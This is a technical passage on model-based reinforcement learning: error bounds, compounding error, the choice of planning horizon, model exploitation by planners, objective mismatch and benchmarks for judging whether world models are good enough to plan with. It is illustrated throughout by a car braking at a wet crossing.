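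Both bounds apply to the value of a single policy. An agent that plans in the model can lose up to twice as much, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one, each by the full amount. At γ = 0.99 the guarantee then limits the loss only to 99.5 out of a possible 100, which is almost uninformative.

Real losses are usually much smaller, as they were when the car's model merged wet and dry roads. In the worst-case example, every error moves the agent permanently from the best state to the worst. At the crossing, most errors occur in states where they have no effect, and a car that brakes one step too late usually still stops.

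The lemma is also hard to apply in practice, because it needs the largest error over all states and actions, including ones nobody has tried. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that uses the average error on the recorded data, but adds a term that grows with the difference between the agent's policy and the policy that collected the data. At γ = 0.9 this term is 283 × √ε_π, where ε_π is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. A divergence of 0.001, roughly the difference between braking in 50 and in 52 per cent of cases, already adds 8.9 to a bound on values that cannot exceed 10. This makes the bound useless as a number, but the term does identify the danger that a better policy usually leads away from the data near which the model is reliable.

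### Compounding error

To predict more than one step ahead, a one-step model has to take its own prediction as the next input, so any error in one prediction affects the ones after it. The inputs also become less like the training data. For example, a network trained only on real street scenes may have to continue from one in which a pedestrian is half inside a parked van, and nothing in its training determines what it predicts there.

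Suppose each prediction adds a new error of at most ε, and each step multiplies the error already present by at most K. After n steps the error is at most

ε (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 1 centimetre and n = 20, this is 20 centimetres if K = 1, but 1.87 metres if K = 1.2, and less than 5 centimetres if K = 0.8. Some researchers therefore restrict K while training the model, which works as long as the environment doesn't magnify small differences. A model with a small K can't be accurate where the environment does magnify them, for example when a half-second difference determines whether a pedestrian crosses in front of the car or behind it.

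Another remedy is a multistep model, which predicts all the resulting states at once from the current state and a sequence of actions, so it never uses its own output as input. However, predicting ten steps ahead is harder to learn than predicting one, and Luo and colleagues warn that the model's direct predictions can have larger errors.

### How far ahead to look

The simplest defence against model error is to plan over a shorter horizon than the one on which the policy will be evaluated. This saves computation, and *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that it can also give a better policy when the model is learned from limited data.

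Jiang and colleagues distinguish the discount factor the designer uses to judge the agent, γ_eval, from the one the agent uses for planning, γ. If γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the best immediate reward in each state, so errors in the transition probabilities don't affect it. As γ grows, more policies would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. Jiang and colleagues prove that the set of such policies never loses a member as γ increases, because any policy that is optimal for a short horizon is also optimal for a longer one in a slowed-down version of the environment, where the state often stays the same. For γ close to 1, the set contains nearly every policy.

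Planning with a long horizon is therefore like fitting a very flexible curve to a few points. The agent picks the best of an enormous number of policies according to noisy estimates, and the winner partly owes its place to the noise. With rewards between 0 and 1, S states, A actions, n records for each pair and a set Π of candidate policies, the loss is at most

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² × √( ln(2SA|Π|/δ) / (2n) )

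with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted and falls as γ rises. The second is the cost of overfitting and rises with γ. For 10 states, 2 actions, 100 records of each pair, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 5,200 if the agent plans with γ = 0.99 and about 140 if it plans with γ = 0.9. Values can't exceed 100, so neither figure guarantees anything, but the direction is right.

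Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, evaluating the agent with a discount factor of γ_eval = 0.99. The agent fitted a model to between 5 and 50 recorded sequences of ten steps. On average, the best discount factor for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. The best agents therefore planned two or three steps ahead, although about a hundred steps mattered for their evaluation. But random problems favour short planning horizons, because each action leads to one of only five of the ten states and its effects soon fade. In driving, by contrast, an agent that planned only three steps ahead at full speed would respond to a red light too late to stop.

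The same pattern appeared when the model was exact but the search was limited. In RockSample, where a robot looks for valuable rocks, Jiang and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated rollouts per decision. An intermediate search depth was always best, and the best depth increased with the number of rollouts. A few thousand rollouts sample only a small part of what can happen, so the search tree is itself an inaccurate model.

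To choose the horizon, they split the records into three parts, fitted a model to two of them, and evaluated the resulting policy in a model fitted to the third. They repeated this for each part and each candidate γ, and the γ they selected gave a loss close to that of the best fixed γ at every amount of data. The method is biased because a model fitted to few records looks less random than the environment, which can make a short-sighted policy seem better than it is.

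With an exact model and enough computing time, a short planning horizon can only make decisions worse. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss. The best horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where there is less of it. A driving agent, for example, might plan far ahead on an empty road but only a little way ahead near a crowded crossing. The agent in the paper learned considerably more efficiently than the model-based and model-free agents it was compared with.

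Neural network models show a similar optimum. *HaM-World* (2026) presents an agent for simulated robot control and, after training, varies only its planning horizon. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance fell by 9 to 86 per cent on three of them, and planning took three to five times as long.

### Using the model for extra practice

An agent can use its model as a practice ground. Dyna, the example of background planning from 1990, applies the Q-learning update to simulated transitions as well as real ones. *When to Trust Your Model*, a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues, adapted the idea to neural networks under the name model-based policy optimization, or MBPO:

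1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores each transition.
2. It fits several neural networks to the stored transitions, each of which predicts a distribution over next states.
3. It draws many stored states and simulates a few steps from each with its current policy.
4. It updates the policy on the simulated transitions with an ordinary model-free method, and then returns to the first step.

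The third step limits compounding error. Every rollout starts from a state the agent has visited, so a five-step rollout accumulates at most five steps of error, even if the task lasts a thousand steps. The starting states come from all over the recorded experience, so the agent still practises every part of the task. According to Luo and colleagues, such methods keep their rollouts below about ten steps because of the squared horizon in the simulation lemma.

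MBPO's model adds computation during training, when each real step leads to many simulated steps and repeated policy updates. Choosing an action takes little computation because the agent only runs its policy network once, which suits driving a car, where the agent has little time to decide.

Experience replay, in which the agent stores real transitions and learns from them repeatedly, is a strong alternative to simulated practice, and it never trains the agent on a false transition. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) examines when a learned model is more useful than replay. In its example, an agent has once seen a fallen tree that bridged a stream with food on the other side, and has once pushed over a rotten tree somewhere else. It now stands by a stream, next to a rotten tree. Replay gives the agent no reason to push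 this tree, because it has no record of doing so beside a stream. A model that has learned what pushing does to rotten trees can simulate the tree falling and bridging the stream.

They also prove a general version for deterministic problems with known rewards. If an agent rules out the models that contradict its data, it is left with a set of possible value functions. If it only requires that the value function satisfy the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions, the set is at least as large, and sometimes larger. The two sets are equal if any transition table is possible, because then one transition reveals nothing about another. The advantage of ruling out models comes from structure in the environment, such as the fact that a wall blocks the agent whatever the rest of the maze looks like.

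An experiment in small mazes was consistent with this. The agents learned from every transition in mazes with one wall, plus some transitions from mazes with two. When the extra data covered only the path to the goal, the replay agent chose wrong actions and the model-based agents did not. When the extra data covered only the cell furthest from the goal, ten-step rollouts succeeded and one-step rollouts failed. In larger tests, where all agents used 320 transitions per update, the model-based agents did better than the replay agent on random mazes and on a puzzle with buttons once the problems became complex. The replay agent did better in an environment without such structure.

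### A wrong model that taught better than the right one

In a third test, Young and colleagues found that agents that practised in some of the learned models did better on harder versions of the game PanFlute than an agent that practised in a perfect copy of the game. PanFlute has n pipes, and each action lights the cell at the bottom of one of them. The light then climbs one cell per step and goes out at the top. The agent gets a reward only when the tops of all the pipes are lit at once, which requires n actions in the right order. With nine pipes, random play manages this once in 387 million attempts.

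The learned models' errors helped the agent learn. The real game gives no reward for lighting eight of the nine pipes. The networks predicted a reward that rose with the number of lit pipes, so the agent could improve one pipe at a time. One type of network also overestimated the chance that all nine would light up when most were about to. To check this explanation, Young and colleagues froze copies of a model at various stages of its training and trained a new agent with each. A half-trained copy worked best. Copies that had trained longer smoothed the reward less, and their agents took longer to learn.

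A model's errors may not always help in this way. At the crossing, a smoothed penalty might help by giving the car a signal some distance before the line, while smoothed braking would make it harder to distinguish stopping in time from almost stopping. Young and colleagues advise care for this reason. The result also complicates comparisons, since an agent may do well because of unintended errors in its model.

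### Planning afresh at every step

Instead of training a policy in advance, an agent can use its model at the moment of decision. In model-predictive control it repeats the following steps every time it acts:

1. Draw many candidate sequences of N actions, some at random and some from a learned policy.
2. Simulate each in the model and add up its predicted rewards, plus an estimate of what the final state is worth.
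3. Keep the best sequences, draw new candidates near them, and repeat this a few times.
4. Take only the first action of the winning sequence, observe the result, and start again.

The score of a sequence is

r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹ r̂_N₋₁ + γᴺ Q(ẑ_N, π(ẑ_N))

where r̂ and ẑ are predicted rewards and latent states, π is the learned policy and Q its estimated value. TD-MPC2, the agent whose latent model combines several prediction targets, works this way with N = 3. The value estimate covers everything after the third step.

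An agent can limit the effect of model errors by taking only the first action of its plan, observing the resulting state, and planning again from there. Each observation replaces the model's prediction, so errors don't compound over many steps in the real environment. If the reward changes, the agent can score plans with the new reward without relearning how the environment responds to its actions, although it still has to update its value estimate. When there are only a few possible actions, the agent can plan with Monte Carlo tree search. MuZero, for example, runs 800 simulations per move in board games.

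The algorithm above takes a lot of computation. A common version of it, the cross-entropy method, used 9,000 rollouts per decision in the experiments of *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. At that rate, a car that made ten decisions a second would need 90,000 rollouts per second.

The planner in that paper, RP1, needs nine. It starts from a default plan and simulates it. A value network then estimates how many steps the predicted end state is from the goal, and RP1 computes how this estimate would change with each action in the plan. A second network uses this information to propose a better plan, and the process repeats. The second network was trained inside the frozen world model to learn which changes tend to improve a plan. The table shows how often each planner got a robot arm to move a cube to its target 25 or 100 steps away. All the planners use LeWorldModel as the world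 model and a learned value estimate.

| Planner | Rollouts per decision | 25 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 56% | 45% |
| Learned, by imitating a stronger planner | 256 | 64% | 54% |
| Gradient descent on the plan | 3,000 | 77% | 71% |
| Cross-entropy method | 9,000 | 80% | 78% |
| RP1 | 9 | 93% | 85% |

RP1 reduces planning time less than it reduces the number of rollouts, because a graphics processor can run many rollouts in parallel. It was 13 times faster than the cross-entropy method for a single planner and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared one processor. RP1 also has to be retrained for each world model and each distance to the goal, while the older methods work with any model without retraining.

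A planner's success depends in good part on how it scores the end state. In a task where the agent has to go through a door into the next room, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 13 per cent of long attempts when it used the straight-line distance to the goal in the latent space. With the same model and a learned estimate of the distance, it succeeded in 73 per cent. The paper proves that two equally exact models can disagree about which of two goals is nearer, so accurate prediction does not guarantee that the end state is scored well.

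### Model exploitation

A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted value, which may be high only because the model overestimates it. Suppose that all plans are really worth 0, and that the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 plans will appear to be worth 1.54 on average, and the best of 1,000 will appear to be worth 3.24, so searching more plans tends to select larger errors. This effect is called model exploitation, and it is why planning with a model that is accurate on average can still produce poor plans.

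*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) trained a model and an imitation policy on 164 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. Following the policy covered 72 per cent of the target on average, but using the model to search for actions close to the policy's reduced this to 44 per cent. Demonstrations show only the actions that experts chose, and planning also requires predicting the results of other actions.

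Pandya then added the true outcomes of thousands of slightly altered action sequences to the training data, after which search covered 78 per cent. Its plans were still far too optimistic, predicting 10.9 pixels of progress on average and achieving 1.2. Scoring the same proposals in the exact simulator raised coverage by another 12 points, but using exact simulation only during the proposal stage made no detectable difference. In this task the planner could already propose good actions, but it failed because it did not score them accurately.

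In some of RP1's failed attempts, the gripper missed the cube, but the world model predicted that the cube would stick to it anyway. Better search can't correct this error, so RP1 ran another round of the model-based loop with its own rollouts as new data. Success rose from 93 to 95 per cent with LeWorldModel, and from 85 to 93 per cent after two rounds with a second world model. These false predictions became much rarer but did not disappear.

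Collecting more data this way works only if the agent can fail without serious harm. Other remedies make the planner more cautious. PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, plans with an ensemble of networks that learn from different random samples of the same records, and scores each action sequence by its average result. If five networks make independent errors, averaging their results divides the standard deviation of the error by √5, and the best of 1,000 worthless plans appears to be worth 1.45 instead of 3.24. *When to Trust Your Model* uses the same kind of ensemble to train a policy instead of planning at each step.

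The crossing shows that an ensemble protects the agent only from errors on which its members disagree. Suppose the car has tried to brake five times on wet roads and the brakes failed once. A random sample of five from these records, drawn with replacement, misses the failure with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Typically, then, one or two of five models will predict that the brakes never fail, but the planner will still account for the risk because the others predict it. If the brakes happened to work all five times, no sample contains a failure, and all five models will wrongly predict that the brakes never fail.

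In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed set of records and can't try actions to see what happens. An optimistic method like R-MAX, which assumes the best about untried actions, would fail badly because the agent could never correct those assumptions. Two methods from 2020 are pessimistic instead. Tianhe Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from each simulated reward, in proportion to the model ensemble's uncertainty about that step. Rahul Kidambi and colleagues end a simulated rollout with a large penalty as soon as it reaches a situation too unlike those in the records. Both methods keep the agent close to what the records cover, so it may never discover better behavior that they don't contain.

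Some planners first generate a target state and then plan a route to it, which allows a different kind of model exploitation. The generator can produce states that no agent could reach, or that the agent can't reach from its current state. Zhao (2025) writes in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that most such agents accept these targets without checking whether they are reachable. Zhao trains a separate evaluator to estimate whether the agent can reach each target and to reject those it can't. This considerably improved several kinds of planning agents, including some that plan when making a decision and others that plan in the background.

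### When search makes a good agent worse

In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) dispute the long-held assumption that search with a learned model disappoints because the model is inaccurate. Their first example has a perfect model and a perfect value function. The agent walks along a chain of states with ten possible actions in each. One action moves it forward, the other nine drop it into a dead end, and the reward is at the far end. The planner draws 1,000 random action sequences and picks the best. The probability that at least one sequence avoids the dead ends is 0.63 for three-step sequences but one in ten million for ten-step sequences. Taking the action with the highest value would work every time.

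They then compared two agents with similar networks and similar model errors. TD-MPC2 uses search. MR.Q does not, but it also trains a dynamics model, which helps shape its latent state. Adding TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q made it worse on 16 of 17 simulated robot tasks, and removing search from TD-MPC2 made it worse on 12 of the 17. Differences in model accuracy did not explain these results.

Chang and colleagues trace the damage to the value function. Its training target is r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), which uses the action that the policy network would take next. But the agent takes the actions that search prefers, so it rarely tries the policy's actions, and nothing corrects their values when they are too high. The planner then uses the same inflated estimates to score the ends of its rollouts. Using search to choose the action in the target would remove the mismatch but require a separate search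 for each of the 256 transitions in every training batch.

One remedy, used by the agent MRS.Q, is to train ten value functions and always use the lowest of the ten estimates, in both training and scoring. MRS.Q plans three steps ahead. On the hardest set of tasks, in which a simulated humanoid has working hands, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.31 for MR.Q and 0.38 for MR.Q with plain search. The gain was smaller on a set of standard locomotion tasks, where MRS.Q scored 1.54 and MR.Q scored 1.46. On another set, MR.Q did slightly better without any search and with much less computation.

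These results show that accuracy is not enough, but it may still be important. Errors have little time to compound over a horizon of three steps. Pandya's planner also looked only 12 steps ahead, and exact scores helped it a great deal.

Cheng and colleagues describe the same mismatch as a vicious circle, in which search favours actions with overestimated values and the next round of learning builds on those estimates. They prove that the mismatch can shift a value update by up to γ√(2d) times the largest Q-value, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the search policy and the policy that collected the data. For d = 0.02 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 19 per cent of that value. Their agent therefore has no separate planner and learns values for the same policy that it uses to act. This policy starts from a random action sequence and refines it in several steps, each guided by rollouts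 in the world model, while a penalty keeps the result close to the actions in the data.

### Training the model against its exploiter

All these remedies take the model as given and restrain the planner. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, change the training of the model instead. The usual loss rewards accuracy on average, so a model can be right 99 per cent of the time and wrong about the one transition that a planner will learn to seek out. They set up a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose value in the model differs most from its value in reality, and the other adjusts the model to reduce that difference:

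minimise over models, the maximum over policies of | V_π(real) − V_π(model) |

This is close to proper value equivalence, which requires each policy to have the same value in the model as in the real environment.

Searching over all policies is impractical, so Dann and colleagues also analyse an easier game. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, and the model learns to generate transitions that the critic mistakes for real ones. The guarantee for this game contains a factor κ, which measures how much more often a situation might occur under some policy than in the training data. If the data contain no braking from full speed, κ is infinite and the guarantee provides no useful bound.

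To find the missing data, Dann and colleagues define a new decision problem with the real environment's transitions, in which the reward for each step is the size of the model's error there. An agent that maximizes this reward goes where the model is most wrong, and standard reinforcement learning methods can train it. They prove that the highest total reward in this problem, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on how much any policy can exploit the model, and that alternating between collecting such data and correcting the model converges. In experiments on a controlled two-dimensional problem, the approach reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the model performed nearly as well in the real environment as the best possible ones.

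The method requires the agent to deliberately seek out situations where its model fails. This is an efficient way to learn in a simulator or on a test track. On a public road, however, a braking model is most wrong in situations a car should avoid, such as approaching a wet crossing at full speed, so a designer would have to collect those data elsewhere.

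## Testing whether a model is good enough to plan with

Before an agent plans with a model, its designer has to decide whether the model is accurate enough. Comparing models by their average prediction error on records they have not seen can rank a model that is good for planning far behind a bad one, even though most models learn by reducing that same error on recorded data.

Suppose the shopfronts near the crossing pass in a fixed order, so that a perfect model could predict the next one. Model A ignores the order and gives each of the 25 backgrounds the same probability, but it has the right braking probabilities for wet and dry roads. Model B predicts every shopfront correctly but merges wet roads with dry ones. Predictions like these are commonly scored by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A's log loss is higher than a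 perfect model's by ln 25 ≈ 3.2 at every step. B's is higher by 0.027 on average when the car brakes, and is the same otherwise. A's extra loss is therefore more than a hundred times B's. But a car that plans with A drives as well as one that plans with a perfect model, while a car that plans with B runs the light once in 125 wet approaches instead of once in 625.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Designers train a model to give high probability to the recorded next states (a high likelihood), but then use it to earn reward. Lambert and colleagues studied how likelihood relates to reward in PETS, the planner that averages over an ensemble of networks. They trained 1,000 models of the pole-balancing task and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood with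 the reward its planner earned. Models with a higher likelihood on expert runs tended to earn more, but they found no clear trend when they measured likelihood on records from the whole range of states.

They also tested whether a good model could be made worse for planning without lowering its likelihood. They took a pole-balancing model whose planner earned a reward of 176, close to expert level, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters. An automatic search looked for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The original and altered models led to similar plans except at one moment, when a small change in the prediction greatly changed the outcome.

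They partly remedied this by giving more weight in training to errors near an expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory beforehand. Models trained only on points very close to that trajectory did worse, because the planner strayed from it and the models could not predict what would happen there.

### Errors on the variables that matter

The models in that study differed in many ways at once. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a task that let them move a fixed amount of error from one variable to another. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid has to pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Six of the twelve state variables matter: the agent's coordinates, the key's coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, which affect neither the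 reward nor the first six, are a colour that stays the same throughout an episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two wandering objects.

The study tests 55 models. Of these, 48 consist of the true rules plus random noise, with one noise level for the relevant variables and another for the irrelevant ones, and the other seven are neural networks. The study pairs every model with the same kind of planner, which simulates every possible sequence of the next few actions and scores the end states with the exact optimal values. The planner then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

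Wang and colleagues compared two measures of error over ten-step rollouts. Total error is the average squared error over all 12 variables. Decision-relevant prediction error, or DRPE, averages over only the six relevant variables and weights each by how much a change in it alters the optimal value. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the planner's success rate. The correlation is −1 if a lower error always goes with a higher success rate, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

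| Models | Total error | DRPE |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | −0.25 | −0.84 |
| 48 with added noise | −0.32 | −0.98 |
| 7 neural networks | +0.43 | +0.43 |

Two of the noisy models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152. The first had noise only on irrelevant variables, and planning with it succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes, the same rate as with the true rules. The second had most of its noise on relevant variables, and planning with it succeeded in 37 per cent.

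Small errors on relevant variables did not reduce success, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell. The success rate stayed at 97 per cent with noise of a tenth of a cell per step, dropped to 85 per cent with a fifth of a cell, and fell quickly with larger noise. Noise reduced success more when the planner searched more steps ahead, because it builds up along a rollout.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this is true by construction. Their planner never reads the irrelevant variables, so errors in them cannot affect its choices. A planner that scores states with a neural network may well respond to irrelevant details. The experiment adds a measurement of how poorly the usual score predicts success, even in a very simple task.

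Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second task on the same grid, the colour determines which of two cells is the goal and which is a hazard. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour (total error 0.310) with one that had equal noise on the flipping bit (0.333). Planners using either model succeeded 97 per cent of the time in the original task. In the second task, the planner with noise on the colour succeeded 82 per cent of the time and the other 97 per cent, even though the first planner's model had the lower total error. Similarly, a model that ignores whether the road is wet may be good enough to choose a route through town but too crude to decide when to brake.

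DRPE did not predict how well the neural networks would work for planning. Its correlation in the table is positive, so networks with larger errors tended to do better, although seven networks are too few to establish a trend. One network trained without the irrelevant variables had the lowest DRPE of all but succeeded in only 4 per cent of episodes, because its rollouts drifted into states unlike its training data.

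Another network learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent hardly ever reached the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", and the planner treats anything below 0.5 as not carrying. Every simulated route to the goal therefore ended at a locked door, and in every episode the agent wandered until time ran out. The network's average error on this variable was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network that usually succeeded. The average covered all steps, so it hid a failure that happened at only one of them.

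Using DRPE also requires a designer to know which variables matter. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data, the estimate put about 40 per cent of the weight on irrelevant variables, and the resulting score was no better than total error. Adding only the fixed colour to the list of relevant variables weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables made no difference, but only because the noise affected all six equally. They therefore recommend reporting the error on each variable separately. Their results cover only a 12-variable grid, not models that learn from camera images.

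### Many actions from one state

A planner needs to know how the results of different actions differ, but recorded data contain only one action at each moment. A model can often predict the recorded future well by continuing whatever was already moving. Pandya's two block-pushing models had nearly the same 15-step error on recorded actions, 0.011 and 0.012. On random actions, the one trained only on demonstrations had more than three times the other's error in predicting the block, and did slightly worse than a forecast that assumed the agent would do nothing.

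Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, tested this systematically. They restored a simulator to exactly the same physical state 300 times and ran a different action sequence each time. Let zⱼ be the latent state that the encoder gives for the real outcome of sequence j, let pⱼ be the model's prediction of it, and let a bar mean the average over all the sequences. Then

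average of ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The first term on the right is the error common to all actions, and the second is the error in the predicted differences between their outcomes.

Suppose a car will travel 10 metres in the next second if it brakes gently and 8 metres if it brakes hard. One model predicts 13 and 11 metres. Both predictions are 3 metres too long, so the average squared error is 9, all of it common to both actions. Another model predicts 8.5 and 9.5 metres. Its average squared error is only 2.25, but all of it is specific to the action, and a planner using this model to stop quickly would brake gently.

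Errors shared by all the predictions can matter too. If the car should end up 12 metres further on, gentle braking is the better choice, but the first model predicts that both options will miss by 1 metre. In a latent space with many dimensions, the effect of a shared error depends on its direction. If it is perpendicular to all the differences between the predicted outcomes, it leaves their ranking unchanged, however large it is.

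Min and colleagues applied this test to four kinds of latent model, including DreamerV3 and DINO-WM, on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm and moving a cube. They used 256 starting states for each task. They then used the true outcomes to correct the predictions in two ways, one fixing only the error common to all actions and the other fixing only the differences between actions.

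The common error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In 6 of those 14, however, correcting the smaller part led to better decisions. The model's ranking of the 300 sequences agreed better with the physical results, and its 30 top-ranked sequences ended closer to the goal. Correcting the common part was not clearly better in any of the 16, though many of the comparisons were inconclusive. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, where the simulator carried out the average of the chosen sequences, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. So there is no general rule about which part to correct, even when the size of each part is known.

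No agent could make these corrections itself, because they require the true outcomes. Min and colleagues also tried to reduce the action-specific error by training, using six loss functions and 72 training runs. Some of the losses reduced it, but none clearly improved task success. One reason may be that a squared-error loss favours predictions of small movements. When the direction in which an action will push the block is uncertain, predicting almost no movement reduces the expected error. On the block-pushing task, further training of this kind reduced the predicted differences between actions 20 model steps ahead from 71 to 25 per cent of their true size.

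The same set-up can show whether a planner's errors come from its predictions or from its measure of distance to the goal. Min and colleagues encoded the real outcome of each action sequence, in place of the predicted one, and ranked the sequences by that outcome's distance to the goal in latent space. For LeWorldModel, this raised the correlation with the physical ranking from 0.46 to 0.98 on the jointed-arm task and from 0.19 to 0.63 on block pushing. The predictions therefore lost most of the useful information on the arm task and a good deal of it on block pushing. On the cube task, the correlation was close to zero either way for all five kinds of model tested. Better predictions would not help there, because distance in the latent space does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

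An encoder can also reduce prediction error without making the model better for planning. Min and colleagues report that when LeWorldModel was trained without the regulariser that prevents representation collapse, its prediction error fell more than ten-thousandfold, but success fell on every task.

| Task | With regulariser | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 92% | 2% |
| Moving between two rooms | 88% | 40% |
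| Reaching with a jointed arm | 56% | 18% |
| Moving a cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 attempts, but the drops are large. Each encoder has its own units, so latent errors from two different encoders are not comparable even when neither has collapsed.

### Benchmarks that score decisions

Few standard tests check whether a model's predictions are good enough to act on. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) surveys 160 benchmarks for robots and world models. Of these, 113 measure how often an agent succeeds, and 43 measure the quality of predictions without acting on them. Only four turn predictions into actions and score the result. Almost none test predictions of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

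Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that work on video-generating world models has run into objective mismatch again without using the earlier research on it. Of the roughly forty papers they examined that use world models to train, evaluate or plan for robots, most reported how closely the predicted video matched the recorded one, the final success rate, or both. About a dozen checked whether the model ranks policies in the right order. Almost none reported the exploitability gap, the difference between the value a model predicts for a plan optimised against it and the value the plan actually achieves. The over-optimistic plans of Pandya's planner are an example of this gap.

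Video quality is a poor guide to whether a model is good enough to plan with. Yu and colleagues cite WorldArena, a benchmark that scores models on 16 measures of video quality and on their usefulness for control. The two sets of scores rank the models differently. *World-in-World* (2025), which lets models plan in four interactive environments, found that a model's response to actions mattered more than its visual quality. Extra training on records of actions and observations also helped more than using a better video generator. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that a model's ability to rank policies correctly is more informative than its pixel accuracy.

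The AI company Reka has tried two ways of scoring decisions directly. In an earlier version of Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a fixed policy that can already do the task acts in the real environment but sees only the images that the model predicts. The score is the policy's return divided by its usual return. If it normally earns 200 but earns 150 with the model's images, the score is 0.75. In a random environment, even a perfect model can predict a future that does not happen, so the benchmark gives the model real observations at fixed intervals.

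Reka fixes the policy in advance because an agent that trains inside a model can learn to avoid situations where the model is wrong, which keeps its return high even though the model is poor.

The Reka benchmark now uses a simpler test. The model receives a short history and five action sequences, four that look alike and one random one. It predicts the total reward of each, and the benchmark picks the sequence with the highest prediction. The score is

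normalised regret = (best real reward − real reward of the chosen sequence) / (best real reward − real reward of the random sequence)

In one example, a robot arm has to reach a button and press it. The five action sequences earn real rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. A model that leads to choosing the first has a regret of 0, and one that leads to choosing the second has a regret of (620 − 272)/(620 − 33), or 0.59. Because a model can lead to the right choice by luck, a second score compares the predicted rewards with the real ones. The benchmark has more than 100 such tasks, including Atari games and robot manipulation. Each test takes only five rollouts, so the benchmark is practical even for slow video models.

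Reka notes that its test does not cover long tasks in which an agent observes the results and changes its plan. The test also uses only five sequences chosen in advance, and a planner that searches thousands is far more likely to find one that the model overrates.

### A testing procedure

None of these tests is sufficient alone, but together they cover most of the ways a model can be inadequate for planning. A designer could run them in the following order.

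1. Check that merged states behave alike. Find situations that the model treats as the same, take the same action in both, and compare the rewards and the groups they lead to. At the crossing, about 75 braking records from wet roads and 75 from dry ones give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between them. For histories, Yu and colleagues describe a test by Vafa and colleagues of whether a model treats histories that lead to the same true state alike and separates those with different possible futures. The designer can compare only differences that somebody recorded, so a car without a rain sensor would pass. A failure may also be harmless, as it is for wet and dry roads far from the crossing.

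2. Test alternative actions from one state. Restore the state, run many action sequences, and compare the model's ranking of them with the real one. Broader training data raised this rank correlation from 0.49 to 0.80 in Pandya's experiment. A designer can do this in a simulator but not on a street, where no situation ever recurs exactly, so the result is only as reliable as the simulator. The planner may also choose sequences that the test did not include.

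3. Measure the error at the horizon the planner uses, with each prediction fed back in as the next input. One-step error can mislead because later steps can magnify or shrink an early error. The model that Zhang and colleagues designed to control this had a one-step error between 1.48 and 2.19 times that of LeWorldModel, but it succeeded 10 percentage points more often on average. On the cube task, the share of attempts that failed after a promising plan turned out badly fell from 23 to 2 per cent. A long-horizon average still mixes relevant errors with irrelevant ones. In the grid experiment, the error on irrelevant variables kept growing with the horizon and never affected a decision.

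4. Test rare, decisive events separately. List the moments on which success depends, such as picking up the key, a brake failure or a child stepping out, and measure the error at those moments alone. This would have exposed the network that never learned to pick up the key. It cannot expose a failure at an event that nobody thought to list, and there may be little to measure. If a child steps out once in 10,000 steps, a million recorded steps contain about 100 cases.

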